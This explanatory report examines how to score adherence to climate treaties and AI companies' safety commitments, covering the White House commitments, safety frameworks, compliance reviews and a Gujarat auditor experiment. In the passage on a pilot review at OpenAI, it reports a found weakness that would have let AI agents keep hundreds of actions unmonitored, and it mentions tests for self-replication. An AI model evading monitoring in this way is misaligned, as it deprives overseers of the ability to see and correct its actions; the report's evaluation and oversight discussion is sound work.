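Brookings presents the survey as evidence against the fear that governments will set bold goals they don't intend to meet. The survey does count against the claim that bold voluntary promises are usually empty, but it is much weaker evidence that making a promise bolder makes a government more likely to keep it.

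### Why studies of the same pledges disagree

The studies differ in what they count as demanding and in what they count as compliance.

| Study | How it measures demand | How it measures compliance | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downs | Change in behaviour since signing | Does not measure it; scores penalties instead | Deeper agreements have stronger penalties |
| Tørstad and colleagues | Ambition of the pledge | Likelihood of implementation | Negative |
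| NewClimate Institute | Original pledge against a tighter one | Projected emissions under existing policies | Fewer countries on course after tightening |
| Tørstad and Wiborg | Warming implied by the pledge | Infer it from ambition | Vaguer pledges are less ambitious |
| Maamoun and Kornek | Have no measure yet | Targets in laws, policies or strategies | Not yet tested |
| Victor, Lumkowsky and Dannenberg | Experts' ratings, or an independent scientific measure | Experts' confidence that the country will comply | Positive with the ratings, negative with the scientific measure |

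None of the studies of climate pledges compares the ambition of each pledge with whether the government eventually met it. The evidence therefore has to come from forecasts, and some of them make a negative relationship between ambition and compliance almost inevitable. Let *E* be the emissions that existing policies will produce by the target year and *T* the emissions that the pledge allows. In these projections, a country counts as on course if *E* ≤ *T*. The difference *E* − *T* is also the cut that the pledge demands beyond existing policies, so a country is on course only if its pledge demands no further cut.

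The fall from 18 countries to 11 in NewClimate Institute's projections is partly of this kind. If a government tightens its target and the analyst keeps the projected policies fixed, the country can only move closer to missing it. The projection leaves out any new policies the tighter target might prompt, and the Paris Agreement relies on targets prompting such policies. Expert forecasts can allow for future policies, but they depend on how optimistic or pessimistic the experts are.

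Differences between governments can also hide the effect of more demanding pledges within each one. In a hypothetical example, a country with an effective administration has a 90% chance of delivering a 40% cut and a 70% chance of delivering a 50% cut. A country with a weak administration has a 60% chance of delivering a 10% cut and a 30% chance of delivering a 20% cut. If the first pledges 40% and the second 10%, a survey of their pledges would show that the country with the larger pledge is also more likely to keep it, even though each country would be less likely to keep a more demanding one.

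The quality of government institutions probably explains part of the positive result in the 2022 survey, which found it to be an important predictor of credibility. Differences between AI companies could have the same effect. A company with a large security team might promise more than its rivals and keep more of its promises, but that wouldn't show that the rivals would keep the same promises if they made them.

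The measures of ambition are also imperfect. Tørstad and Wiborg define ambition as depth, or how much a country has to change, but they measure it by the global warming that a pledge implies, which depends on how much the country would emit. A country whose emissions were already falling could therefore be rated as ambitious without doing anything new.

### Full compliance with the Kyoto Protocol

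The Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, has the advantage that its results are known. Governments adopted it in 1997, and it set emission limits for 2008 to 2012 for 38 developed countries and economies in transition, including former members of the Eastern Bloc.

*Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) uses final figures to show that 27 of the 36 countries that took part fully kept their domestic emissions within their limits. The other nine, including Japan, Spain and Switzerland, exceeded theirs. Their combined excess was only about 1% of the average annual emissions that the protocol capped. They covered it by buying emission allowances and credits from abroad, which the rules allowed, so all 36 countries complied.

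Together, the countries emitted 2.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year less than their limits allowed. But Shishlov and colleagues attribute 2.2 billion tonnes of this to "hot air", the surplus allowances that former Eastern Bloc countries held because their emissions had fallen for reasons unrelated to the protocol. The rules for counting forests and other land use accounted for another 0.4 billion tonnes.

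Countries could also buy credits from projects that cut emissions in developing countries. These projects generated about 0.3 billion tonnes of reductions a year. A credit represents an extra reduction only if the project would not have gone ahead without the money. A country that buys surplus hot air can also meet its target without anyone cutting emissions.

Two of the countries with limits did not take part through the end of the period. The United States never ratified the protocol, and Canada announced its withdrawal in December 2011, with a year left. As Dufour (2012) concludes in *Le retrait du Canada du Protocole de Kyoto et le droit international public*, Canada left legally, under the protocol's own terms. The compliance figures therefore exclude Canada instead of counting it as a failure.

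If both countries had taken part, the group's margin would have been about a billion tonnes a year smaller. Counting them as two failures among 38 countries lowers the compliance rate only from 100% to about 95%, so the rate barely reflects how much their absence mattered.

Shishlov and colleagues stress that none of these factors alone would have turned the result into a collective failure. Some combinations would have, however. With the hot air excluded and the two missing countries included, the group would have missed its target by about 0.8 billion tonnes a year (2.4 − 2.2 − 1.0). This subtraction ignores how governments would have reacted. If allowances had been scarce, their price would have risen and some countries would probably have cut emissions more at home.

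Full compliance is poor evidence that countries changed their behaviour considerably, although some may have done so. Shishlov and colleagues did not measure how much domestic climate policies contributed, so the protocol may still have had an effect.

### Participation, ambition and compliance

Canada's exit illustrates what *Institutional and environmental effectiveness* (Dimitrov, Hovi and colleagues, 2019) describes as a trilemma: a climate agreement needs broad participation, deep commitments and satisfactory compliance, but has difficulty getting all three at once. Kyoto achieved full compliance among the countries that remained, but it lost two large emitters and gave other countries limits above what they would have emitted anyway. The Paris Agreement attracted nearly every country by letting each choose its own target. ENSURED (2025), a report on its first ten years, finds that this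 flexibility made the agreement more robust but often less effective.

An assessor who sees a high compliance rate should check whether it came from weaker commitments or lower participation. Evidence of this would include signatories that left, companies that refused to join, and demands that negotiators dropped to keep others in.

The trade-off may weaken over time if an agreement starts small. From his fifty agreements, Downs picked fourteen that began with wide membership, soft commitments, near-unanimous voting and no coercive enforcement. He compared them with seven that began with fewer members and much stronger enforcement, and admitted others later. The typical agreement in the second group achieved significantly more cooperation, even after he allowed for the number of members. Nearly a third of the first group appear to have achieved nothing.

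The seven stricter agreements also expanded their membership by an average of 308%, so strong enforcement did not keep other states away permanently. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it covers only seven agreements and relies on the same crude measure of depth. Downs adds that the approach depends on the smaller agreement producing substantial benefits, which will not always happen.

### The costly rule that tanker owners kept

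The political scientist Ronald Mitchell's 1994 study of oil pollution is the clearest counterexample to the idea that more demanding rules get less compliance. It compares the two tanker rules that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom discussed. Owners complied far better with the requirement for separate ballast tanks than with the discharge limits, even though the tanks cost more.

Mitchell's explanation is that breaches of the equipment rule were easy to prevent as well as detect. A captain could discharge oil in mid-ocean without help, but an owner who wanted a tanker without the required tanks needed a shipbuilder to build it, a classification society to certify it and an insurer to cover it.

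This comparison is better evidence than a correlation across unrelated treaties because it holds the industry and the pollutant constant. It contradicts the claim that signatories will always break demanding commitments more often than easy ones, but it is consistent with the enforcement school's view that a large enough penalty can get signatories to keep demanding commitments.

AI companies' promises also vary in how easily outsiders can detect a breach. If a company promises to let outside evaluators test a model before release, the evaluators know whether they got access. If it promises to restrict which employees can copy its model weights, hardly anyone outside the company can tell whether it does. Companies could keep the second promise much less often than the first, even if it demanded no more of them.

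### How strong the pattern is

Demanding promises are probably kept less often when signatories gain by breaking them, outsiders cannot easily detect a breach, and a breach has few consequences for the signatory. The evidence for this is moderate. It consists mainly of a theory that fits several well-documented cases, and of partly circular forecasts for climate pledges. The correlation of 0.74 between depth and enforcement in one set of treaties does not show whether more demanding promises are kept less often. No study discussed here compares observed compliance across many promises while accounting for both depth and enforcement.

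Whether compliance falls as commitments demand more also depends on who makes them. A capable government or company may keep a demanding commitment more reliably than a weaker one keeps an easy commitment. Any fall in compliance can also disappear from the data if the signatories with the hardest targets leave.

Even if compliance falls fairly sharply as commitments demand more, adherence is only a limited clue to how demanding a commitment was. Suppose an assessor thinks a promise is equally likely to be easy or demanding, and that signatories keep 90% of easy promises and 40% of demanding ones (all rates here are invented). A promise that they kept then has a 31% chance of being demanding (0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.90)). If good monitoring and a serious penalty raise the 40% to 85%, that chance becomes 49%, almost the same as the assessor's initial 50%. An adherence score is therefore hard to interpret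 without knowing how likely a breach was to be noticed and what penalty would have followed.

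## Scoring adherence to a commitment

The Kyoto Protocol's compliance rate depends on whether the United States and Canada are included, even though it is based on official emissions data. Company promises about AI are harder to score because their wording is vaguer and no official body tracks whether companies keep them. In the most thorough attempt, Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments on what they had made public by 31 December 2024. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 items (83.3%), Apple met four (13.3%), and the average was 53.3%.

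An assessor who wants to repeat the exercise, or apply it to a newer commitment, can follow six steps:

1. Fix the text of the commitment and the date on which to judge it.
2. Split the text into items that a scorer can answer with yes or no.
3. Decide which items apply to which signatory.
4. State what evidence will count for each item.
5. Have two people score every item without seeing each other's answers.
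6. Report items with no evidence separately from items where the evidence shows a failure.

### Turning a promise into items

Adherence scores can depend on which version of the commitments is used. The July 2023 version covered models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any others released at the time. For the companies that joined that September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best one. This wording would have required much more of a company whose models trailed GPT-4, which would have had little to do under the July version. Wang and colleagues dealt with this by scoring each company's flagship model on the cut-off date.

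Signing dates also affect the comparison. Apple signed in July 2024, so it had about five months to act and publish something, while the other companies had more than 15. Its 13% score reasonably describes what it had disclosed by the end of 2024, but comparing the companies fairly would mean scoring each one the same number of months after it signed.

Wang and colleagues divided each commitment into two to seven items, using word-for-word excerpts from the text. One sentence about societal risks became four items, on trust and safety teams, safety research, privacy and children. They then decided what would satisfy each item. A company met the item on trust and safety teams if it named such a team and showed that the team had adequate resources or authority, which only Google and Inflection did. The scorers gave OpenAI no mark because, although it had a Safety and Security Committee, they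 found no relevant mention of a trust and safety team.

Other items were easier to meet. Meta got the mark for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. The scorers credited any constructive step, even if the company also did something that undercut it. This kept the scoring consistent, but the mark does not show whether a company made children safer overall.

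The strictness of the scoring also varied. No company met the hardest item, which asked companies to help citizens understand the "nature, capabilities, limitations, and impact" of AI. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a $2 million fund for AI literacy among voters and vulnerable communities. Wang and colleagues explain in their item-by-item notes that they withheld OpenAI's mark because the fund's description covered only the technology's capabilities. They read this item much more literally than the one on children.

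The scorers developed these criteria as disagreements came up. It would be safer to try the criteria on a few companies, revise them, and freeze them before scoring the rest. Otherwise scorers may adjust a criterion until it produces the answer they expected.

The number of items per commitment also affects the result. Weighting the eight commitments equally, instead of the 30 items, lowers the average from 53% to 49% and moves Microsoft ahead of Google. Neither method accounts for how much an item requires of a company, which needs a separate estimate.

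### Items that do not apply

The highest score for any commitment was 92.2%, for watermarking and other ways of showing that audio or images came from an AI system. Only eight of the 16 companies made models that produce audio or images, and for the other eight the scorers typically marked the items as met by default. Among the eight companies to which the commitment applied, the average was 83.9% (the item-level table gives 27 marks out of 32, or 84.4%). The default marks therefore raised the score, but it would have been the highest for any commitment without them.

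They distorted comparisons between individual companies more. Stability AI, which makes image models, met three of the four watermarking items and scored 75%. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, scored 100% because its flagship models generate neither audio nor images.

Palantir's scoring also explains why the published paper's abstract gives an average of 17% for the security of model weights while its results section gives 22.9%. Wang and colleagues write in their notes that Palantir was not a frontier model developer as far as they knew, so they marked it as meeting all three weight-security items. With those marks, the companies met 11 of 48 items, or 22.9%. If Palantir is scored zero instead, they met 8 of 48, or 16.7%. The paper also says that eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks, which is true only if Palantir is scored zero.

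The overall average also varies between versions. It is 52% in Wang and colleagues' online abstract, 54% in the published abstract and 53.3% in the published results. The 53.3% figure is the one to use because it matches the item-level table, which has 256 marks out of a possible 480. For weight security, the figure that matches the table is 22.9%, but neither published figure accounts correctly for Palantir, to which the item doesn't apply. Excluding Palantir from both the numerator and the denominator gives 8 out of 45, or about 18%.

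A rough version of the same correction can be made for the whole study. If all 32 watermarking marks for the eight companies without such models were defaults, removing them and Palantir's three other default marks leaves 221 marks out of 445, or just under 50%. The average falls by less than four points, while Palantir's score falls from 14 marks out of 30 (47%) to 7 out of 23 (30%).

### Membership and silence as evidence

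Wang and colleagues collected the companies' own policies, technical reports and press releases by hand, then asked Perplexity, an AI search service, a standard question about each company and each item and checked the pages it returned. They did not use leaks, press reports or outside analysis. This method treats companies alike and lets each one improve its score by disclosing more, but a company could also publish an excellent policy, ignore it and still get the mark.

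Companies can earn some marks just by joining something, as all 16 did through the government-run US AI Safety Institute Consortium. Far fewer could show that information moved:

| Item in the information-sharing commitment | Companies that met it |
|---|---|
| Join or establish a forum | 16 of 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| Belong to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 of 16 |
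| Share non-public information with government | 2 of 16 |

Membership counted towards some of the other items too. Salesforce got credit for sharing information with other companies because it belonged to the AI Alliance, an industry group. Most of the seven companies with a forum that shares information on risks qualified through the Frontier Model Forum, another industry group. Even OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies in the last row, qualified through agreements that allowed the US AI Safety Institute to test their models directly. Such an agreement is much better evidence than consortium membership, but it still shows only that the government could get information, not what it received.

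Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company could fully keep any of the other seven, including the one on model-weight security, and still score zero on it because it hadn't disclosed what it did.

Readers can use the notes, but not the score, to distinguish missing evidence from failure. For example, Adobe met 11 items and missed 19. For nine of those 19, Wang and colleagues found relevant evidence but judged it insufficient, such as internal tests of Adobe's Firefly image models where it was unclear which risks were covered. For the other ten, including all three on weight security, the researchers found no relevant evidence. It would be more informative to report 11 items met, nine not shown by the available evidence, and ten unknown. Adobe's adherence could be anywhere from 37% to 70%, depending on the unknown items and assuming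 the other nine were judged correctly.

A company's silence is stronger evidence of a broken promise for some commitments than for others. Eight companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and secrecy is unlikely to explain those scores, because a bounty that nobody knows about attracts no reports. Suppose half of all companies run a bounty programme, and 95% of those say so publicly. A company that says nothing then has about a 5% chance of running one. Suppose half also have a programme against insider threats, but only 20% of those disclose it. The chance that a silent company has one is then 44% (0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.5)). These rates are invented, but the difference is large enough that an assessor should ask, for each item, whether a company that kept the promise would have had a reason to hide it.

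Companies' own claims can fill some of the gaps, but scorers need to check them too. Meta claimed to have met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models. Wang and colleagues disagreed because they counted only sharing that went beyond public disclosure. They praised Anthropic for a web page that lists its commitments next to the actions it has taken on each. Such a page makes scoring much easier, though the scorer still has to judge whether the actions are enough.

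### How often two scorers agree

Two of the paper's authors scored all 480 combinations of company and item independently, giving a source and a quotation for each answer. They agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%. Two people answering yes-or-no questions will often agree by luck, however, so the raw rate makes the scoring look more reliable than it was. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between scorers, corrects for this:

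**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

Chance agreement depends on how often each scorer marks an item as met. If both marked about 53% of items as met, the same share as in the final scores, they would agree by chance on "met" with probability 0.53² and on "not met" with probability 0.47², or about 0.50 in total. With observed agreement of 0.756, kappa is then (0.756 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or about 0.51.

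A kappa of 0.51 means that the scorers' agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect. That is moderate agreement by the usual rule of thumb, whereas Wang and colleagues call the raw agreement rate substantial. The result does not depend much on the assumption, since kappa would be 0.42 if both scorers had marked 70% of items as met.

The scorers disagreed on 117 items, or about seven per company, and the whole team then discussed each one and settled on a final score. Since one item is worth 3.3 percentage points, small gaps between companies mean little. Google scored 76.7% and Microsoft 73.3%, a difference of one item. The gap between OpenAI and Apple is 21 items, which scorer disagreement can't plausibly explain.

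Both scorers also belonged to the team that wrote the criteria, so outsiders would probably have agreed with them less often. It would help to report agreement for each item as well as overall. Wang and colleagues say that ambiguous wording was a main source of disagreement, and a government could use a low kappa on one item to identify a promise it needs to rewrite before anyone can score it.

### A newer record that measures something else

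The paper came out in October 2025, and its scores describe companies at the end of 2024. The closest recent equivalent is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The Summer 2026 edition uses evidence up to 3 June 2026 and was still the latest edition the institute listed in early December. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment and governance.

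Only four of the nine companies signed the 2023 White House commitments. The table lists their adherence scores alongside their overall grades and the underlying scores from the Future of Life Institute's summary.

| Company | White House items met, December 2024 | AI Safety Index grade, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | C (2.28) |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | C+ (2.66) |
| Google (Google DeepMind in the Index) | 76.7% | C (2.01) |
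| Meta | 66.7% | D+ (1.32) |

The Index's experts used their own view of good practice to grade companies, regardless of what the companies had promised. A company could keep every promise and still get a poor grade if it had promised too little. The grades therefore don't show a decline in adherence and can't be used to update the 2024 adherence scores, though the evidence behind the Index can help to score particular promises.

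The Future of Life Institute's grades are also harder to check. The institute lets each expert decide how much weight to give each indicator, then averages the results. It keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how closely the experts agreed, although they can for the White House scores.

Missing evidence is a problem here too. The institute sent companies a survey so they could describe non-public practices. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer it. They are also the four lowest-ranked companies. Companies with weak safety practices may be less willing to answer questions about them, or the experts may have graded these four lower because they had less evidence to credit. The grades alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

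DeepSeek got an F for risk assessment, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) cites reports that the company has tested its models for self-replication and the ability to carry out cyberattacks, without publishing the results. DeepSeek had also signed a Chinese industry pledge in December 2024 to assess models before release. If the reports are right, it may have kept at least part of that pledge, but the public record would look much the same if it had not.

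### How many Seoul signatories published a framework

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework before the next summit looks much easier to score, but a scorer still has to decide what counts as a framework and what deadline to apply.

Seven of the 16 original signatories appear in the Summer 2026 Index. The Future of Life Institute reports that five of them, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, have published frameworks and updated them. Z.ai, which signed in Seoul under the name Zhipu, has none. The institute urges Mistral, among other companies, to publish a "full" framework, so a scorer would have to decide whether a less than full framework is enough. If only full frameworks count, the adherence rate is five out of seven, or 71%.

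The Index does not cover the other nine: Amazon, Cohere, G42, IBM, Inflection, Microsoft, Naver, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute. The rate for all 16 could therefore be anywhere from 31%, if none of the nine published a framework, to 88%, if all of them did. A scorer can narrow that range by checking the nine developers' websites. Reporting 71% as the rate for Seoul as a whole would be wrong, because the Index covers leading AI developers, which are probably more likely than the others to have published a framework.

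These figures also don't account for the deadline, which was the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. A company that published its first framework a year later would count as a success in 2026 even though it missed the date it agreed to. Frameworks published on time and frameworks that exist now should be reported in separate columns.

By 2026 the promise was no longer purely voluntary. Zhang and colleagues note that a California law, SB 53, has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework since 1 January 2026. Future of Life Institute says the five companies published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. A measure of how well companies kept the voluntary promise should therefore score the frameworks as they stood at the end of 2025 at the latest.

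### When a company rewrites its own promise

A company can edit its own safety framework, whereas no company could edit the 2023 White House commitments by itself. If the company removes a promise before it requires anything burdensome, it never breaks the promise, and a scorer who works from the current text will find perfect adherence.

The most prominent example is Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

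There is a reasonable argument for a condition of that kind. If one careful company stops while its rivals carry on, it may lose its influence over the technology without making anybody safer. The new policy also made additions. According to Anthropic's page on the policy, the rewrite is built around new documents called Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. Future of Life Institute's experts still gave the company the highest grade for safety frameworks, a B-, and its overall grade was C+, the same as in the previous edition. But the institute also urged Anthropic to reverse the change to its pause commitments. It says that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or abandoned similar pledges, which its reviewers called "moving goalposts".

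Suppose a company with a pause pledge keeps training a model for which its safeguards are inadequate, while a close competitor does the same. If the company pledged to pause whenever safeguards are inadequate, it has broken its promise and scores zero. It has not broken a pledge that applies only when it has a significant lead, because that condition isn't met. A scorer who marks inapplicable items as met, as Wang and colleagues did for watermarking, would give the company full marks for that pledge.

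A scorer can guard against this by logging the date of each revision, the old and new wording, the company's stated reason, and whether the change made the promise stricter or looser. Some revisions are improvements, as when Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company. Scorers should also save a copy of each version, because companies often withdraw old documents from their websites.

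With a log, the scorer can judge conduct against the original text as well as the current one. If a company makes ten promises, drops the hardest, adds three easy reporting duties and keeps everything that remains, its adherence to the current text is 12 out of 12. Against the original text, it kept nine promises and withdrew one. Calling the withdrawal a breach would be unfair, since the company may have announced it openly and had good reasons, but counting the promise as kept would be worse because the public has lost the protection it offered.

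The log should also record how close the promise was to taking effect when the company withdrew it. A company that drops a pause pledge while its models are far from dangerous has changed its plans, but one that drops it just as a model approaches the danger threshold has avoided the only situation in which the pledge would have required it to pause.

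## Telling real implementation from box-ticking

A company can leave its promises unchanged and still not carry them out. In the scoring of the 2023 White House commitments, companies got credit for published policies whether or not anyone followed them. The second check is therefore whether the company does what it promised in practice.

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained how a policy and the work it describes can come to differ without anybody planning a fraud. They argued that organisations adopt many of their formal rules and departments because outsiders expect them to, which brings legitimacy and resources whether or not the work improves. But these rules often get in the way of the work or conflict with one another, so organisations "decouple" the rules from the work. Staff carry on as before, the rules stay in place for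 outsiders to see, and managers avoid close inspections that would expose the gap. People also tend to assume in good faith that their colleagues are following the rules.

If Meyer and Rowan are right, checking whether an AI safety policy has ever changed a decision is more useful than checking whether the people behind it are sincere. The executives who signed a safety pledge and the staff who wrote the policy may honestly believe that their company is keeping the pledge, even if it isn't.

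### Signs that a policy exists only on paper

Dates are often the easiest thing to check. A risk assessment finished the day after the company approved a release cannot have guided the approval. The date on the cover may be wrong, so a reviewer should look at the file's version history. Sometimes staff discuss a risk properly and write it up later, but then there should be notes or emails from the time of the discussion.

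Another sign is a safety team that lacks authority or money. A reviewer can find out who can delay a release, whether that person has ever done so, and whether the team gets enough staff time and computing power to run the tests the policy describes. If the budget covers only a third of the tests, the company is probably not running all of them properly.

Testing may also be box-ticking if it never changes a release. If serious testing had a 10% chance of changing each release (an invented rate), the chance of 30 releases in a row without a change would be about 4% (0.9³⁰). Developers often fix problems before the final test, so a reviewer should count every change that testing prompted, including extra safeguards, restricted access and a later launch date.

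Results that bunch just inside a limit are suspicious too. Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards once a model can complete half of a set of dangerous tasks, and its last four models scored 46%, 48%, 47% and 49%. Those scores may reflect what the models can do, but the developer decides how hard to try to draw out a model's abilities, and it could stop trying when the score gets close to 50%. Four results are far too few to settle this statistically, so someone independent would have to repeat the tests.

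### Four kinds of evidence about one promise

Most of these signs can't be seen from outside the company. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) sorts the evidence a reviewer could use into four kinds. The table applies them to a promise to have outside experts test each model before release.

| Kind of evidence | Typical sources | What it could reveal about external testing |
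|---|---|---|
| Structural: how the company intends to govern itself | Public reports on a model, organisation charts, board minutes | Whether the company claims that outsiders tested the model, and who is responsible for arranging it |
| Procedural: how it turns those intentions into procedures | Process documents, approval emails, request tickets | Whether the testers' report arrived before anybody approved the release, and who received it |
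| Operational: what people do day to day | Staff interviews, questions to outside parties, observed meetings | How long the testers had, what the company barred them from trying, and whether anybody acted on their findings |
| Technical: the models and the systems around them | Test results, system logs, the reviewer's own tests | Whether the testers had the version that the company released, and whether their results hold up when somebody repeats them |

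Suppose a company gives outside testers three days with an early version of a model, and their report arrives a week after launch. The company can truthfully write that external experts tested the model, so structural evidence would support a full mark. An assessor could learn from an approval email that the report came late, and from the system logs that the testers had an early version.

Stronger evidence usually takes more resources to gather and exposes more secrets. Questions to outside parties are an exception. Homewood and colleagues class them as operational evidence but rate the confidentiality concerns as low. A reviewer who asks testers what access they had may learn more than from reading policy documents. But testers who hope for access to the next model may be reluctant to complain.

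Employees may also withhold information because they fear retaliation, worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement, or stand to gain financially from a release. If they know a reviewer will read their messages, they can move awkward discussions to channels that leave no record. Homewood and colleagues suggest credibly anonymous interviews and whistleblower protection, which would help but would not remove the financial incentive.

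A pilot review at OpenAI illustrates what technical access can add. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in the company's internal systems. AI agents could have used one to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. An organisation chart or a policy document would have shown only that OpenAI had a monitoring system. OpenAI told the groups it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

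### What a clean compliance review can miss

In a compliance review, an outsider assesses whether a company follows its own safety framework. An adequacy review assesses whether the framework and its implementation are enough to control the risk. A company could pass a compliance review by following a weak framework. By 2025, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to commissioning compliance reviews.

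A reviewer first has to turn the framework into something checkable. One way is to list controls, which are specific policies, processes or technical measures, and test a random selection of them. Homewood and colleagues give the example of keeping a safety case (the company's argument that a model is safe) accurate after release. Their mock controls include naming two staff members as monitors and holding a meeting after each release. These are much easier to check than the original aim, but a company could meet the first control by naming two monitors who never look at the safety case.

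The paper also describes a maturity scale that handles this better. For a promise to forecast when models will reach dangerous capabilities, level two requires a documented process that has some influence on management decisions. At level three, the company forecasts consistently and fully integrates the forecasts into decisions about preparedness. Homewood and colleagues think such scales probably go beyond what a compliance review needs, because a company has to define several levels when only one determines whether it complies. But even asking only whether a process influenced decisions would help expose box-ticking.

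The choice of reviewer affects what a review can find. Homewood and colleagues compare six types of reviewer, giving each five ratings based on their own judgement. The table shows three of the five.

| Reviewer | AI expertise | Experience of compliance reviews | Ability to handle sensitive information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accounting firms | Low | High | High |
| AI evaluation firms, such as METR | High | Low | Medium |
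| Consulting firms | Low | Low | High |
| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security audit firms | Low | Medium | High |
| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium |

No type does well on all three, so the paper suggests combinations, such as an accounting firm that brings in an evaluation firm. Independence from the company is not among the five criteria, but Homewood and colleagues discuss it separately. They note that auditors want to keep large clients and may also sell them other services, but that auditors also have a reputation to protect.

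The company then decides what to disclose. It can say nothing, state that a review took place, publish a summary, or publish a detailed report with the steps it plans to take. It can also give governments or large customers more information than it gives the public. A summary is more credible if the reviewer writes it, because the company could leave out the worst findings.

The paper's "minimalist" option combines many of the weakest choices. An accounting firm with little AI expertise reviews structural evidence and grades the framework's promises as written, at a time that suits the company. The company announces that the review happened and doesn't delay anything in response to the findings. Homewood and colleagues consider this within reach for a company's first review, and it may be a reasonable way to start. But a company whose policies exist only on paper could pass, because the reviewer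 would see little besides its paperwork.

Even a thorough review can give a false impression, especially if the promises are vague. Staff may behave better when they know a review is coming, and if a company has just rewritten its framework, the reviewer will check its conduct against the new text. To interpret a clean result, a reader needs to know which promises the reviewer examined, what evidence they saw, who chose the date, and who paid for the review.

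### An experiment with company-paid auditors

There is unusually good evidence on the last of those questions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment conducted with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to hire a certified auditor, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and reported them to the regulator.

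Under the scheme's rules, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. The regulator also punished polluters, and in the year before the study it cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the plants. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were unreliable and barely reviewed them.

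The experiment covered 473 plants in two regions. The researchers left 240 under the existing system and randomly chose the other 233 for a reformed one, which made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within a couple of weeks.
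4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of plants under the existing system, without warning the auditors that this could happen. The table compares the two systems. In the first, fourth and fifth rows, the figure for reformed audits is the figure for existing audits plus the estimated effect.

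| Result | Existing audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors reported as within the limit, over two years | 83% | 68% |
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' readings for airborne particles at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Readings actually within the limit about six months after the last audits | 57% | 60% |

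For airborne particles, auditors under the existing system reported 73% of plants just inside the limit and 7% over it, while the colleges' readings put 19% just inside and 59% over. If plants had been cleaning up only as much as they had to, or the regulator had set the limit at a level they already met, the colleges' readings would also have bunched just inside the limit.

At plants under the existing system, auditors reported that about 85% of readings across all pollutants were within the limit. When the colleges repeated the measurements, 56% were within the limit, so at least a third of the auditors' passing results were false.

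The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were also 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at the reformed plants, so better auditors joining the reformed system cannot explain that difference. Auditors in the reformed system still reported far more particle readings just inside the limit than the colleges found in that range, so some false reporting continued.

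Pollution also fell, and about six months after the last audits it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the reformed system. Most of the fall was in water pollution, while the change in air pollution was small and statistically insignificant. A few extremely dirty plants under the existing system account for part of the difference, which shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations when the highest 1% of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine, because the same plants had long records of violations.

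The share of readings within the limit barely rose, and the increase could easily be chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, and many of them stayed over the limit. They also risked the toughest regulatory action if their pollution was reported accurately. For plants at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of the regulator's actions were closure warnings or disconnections, compared with under 10% for plants less than 50% over it.

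The reformed plants had a reported compliance rate about 15 percentage points lower than the others, yet they polluted less. An assessor comparing the two reported rates would have preferred the system that produced more false reports and more pollution. The true compliance rate would also have been a poor guide, because it didn't count large cuts by plants that were still over the limit.

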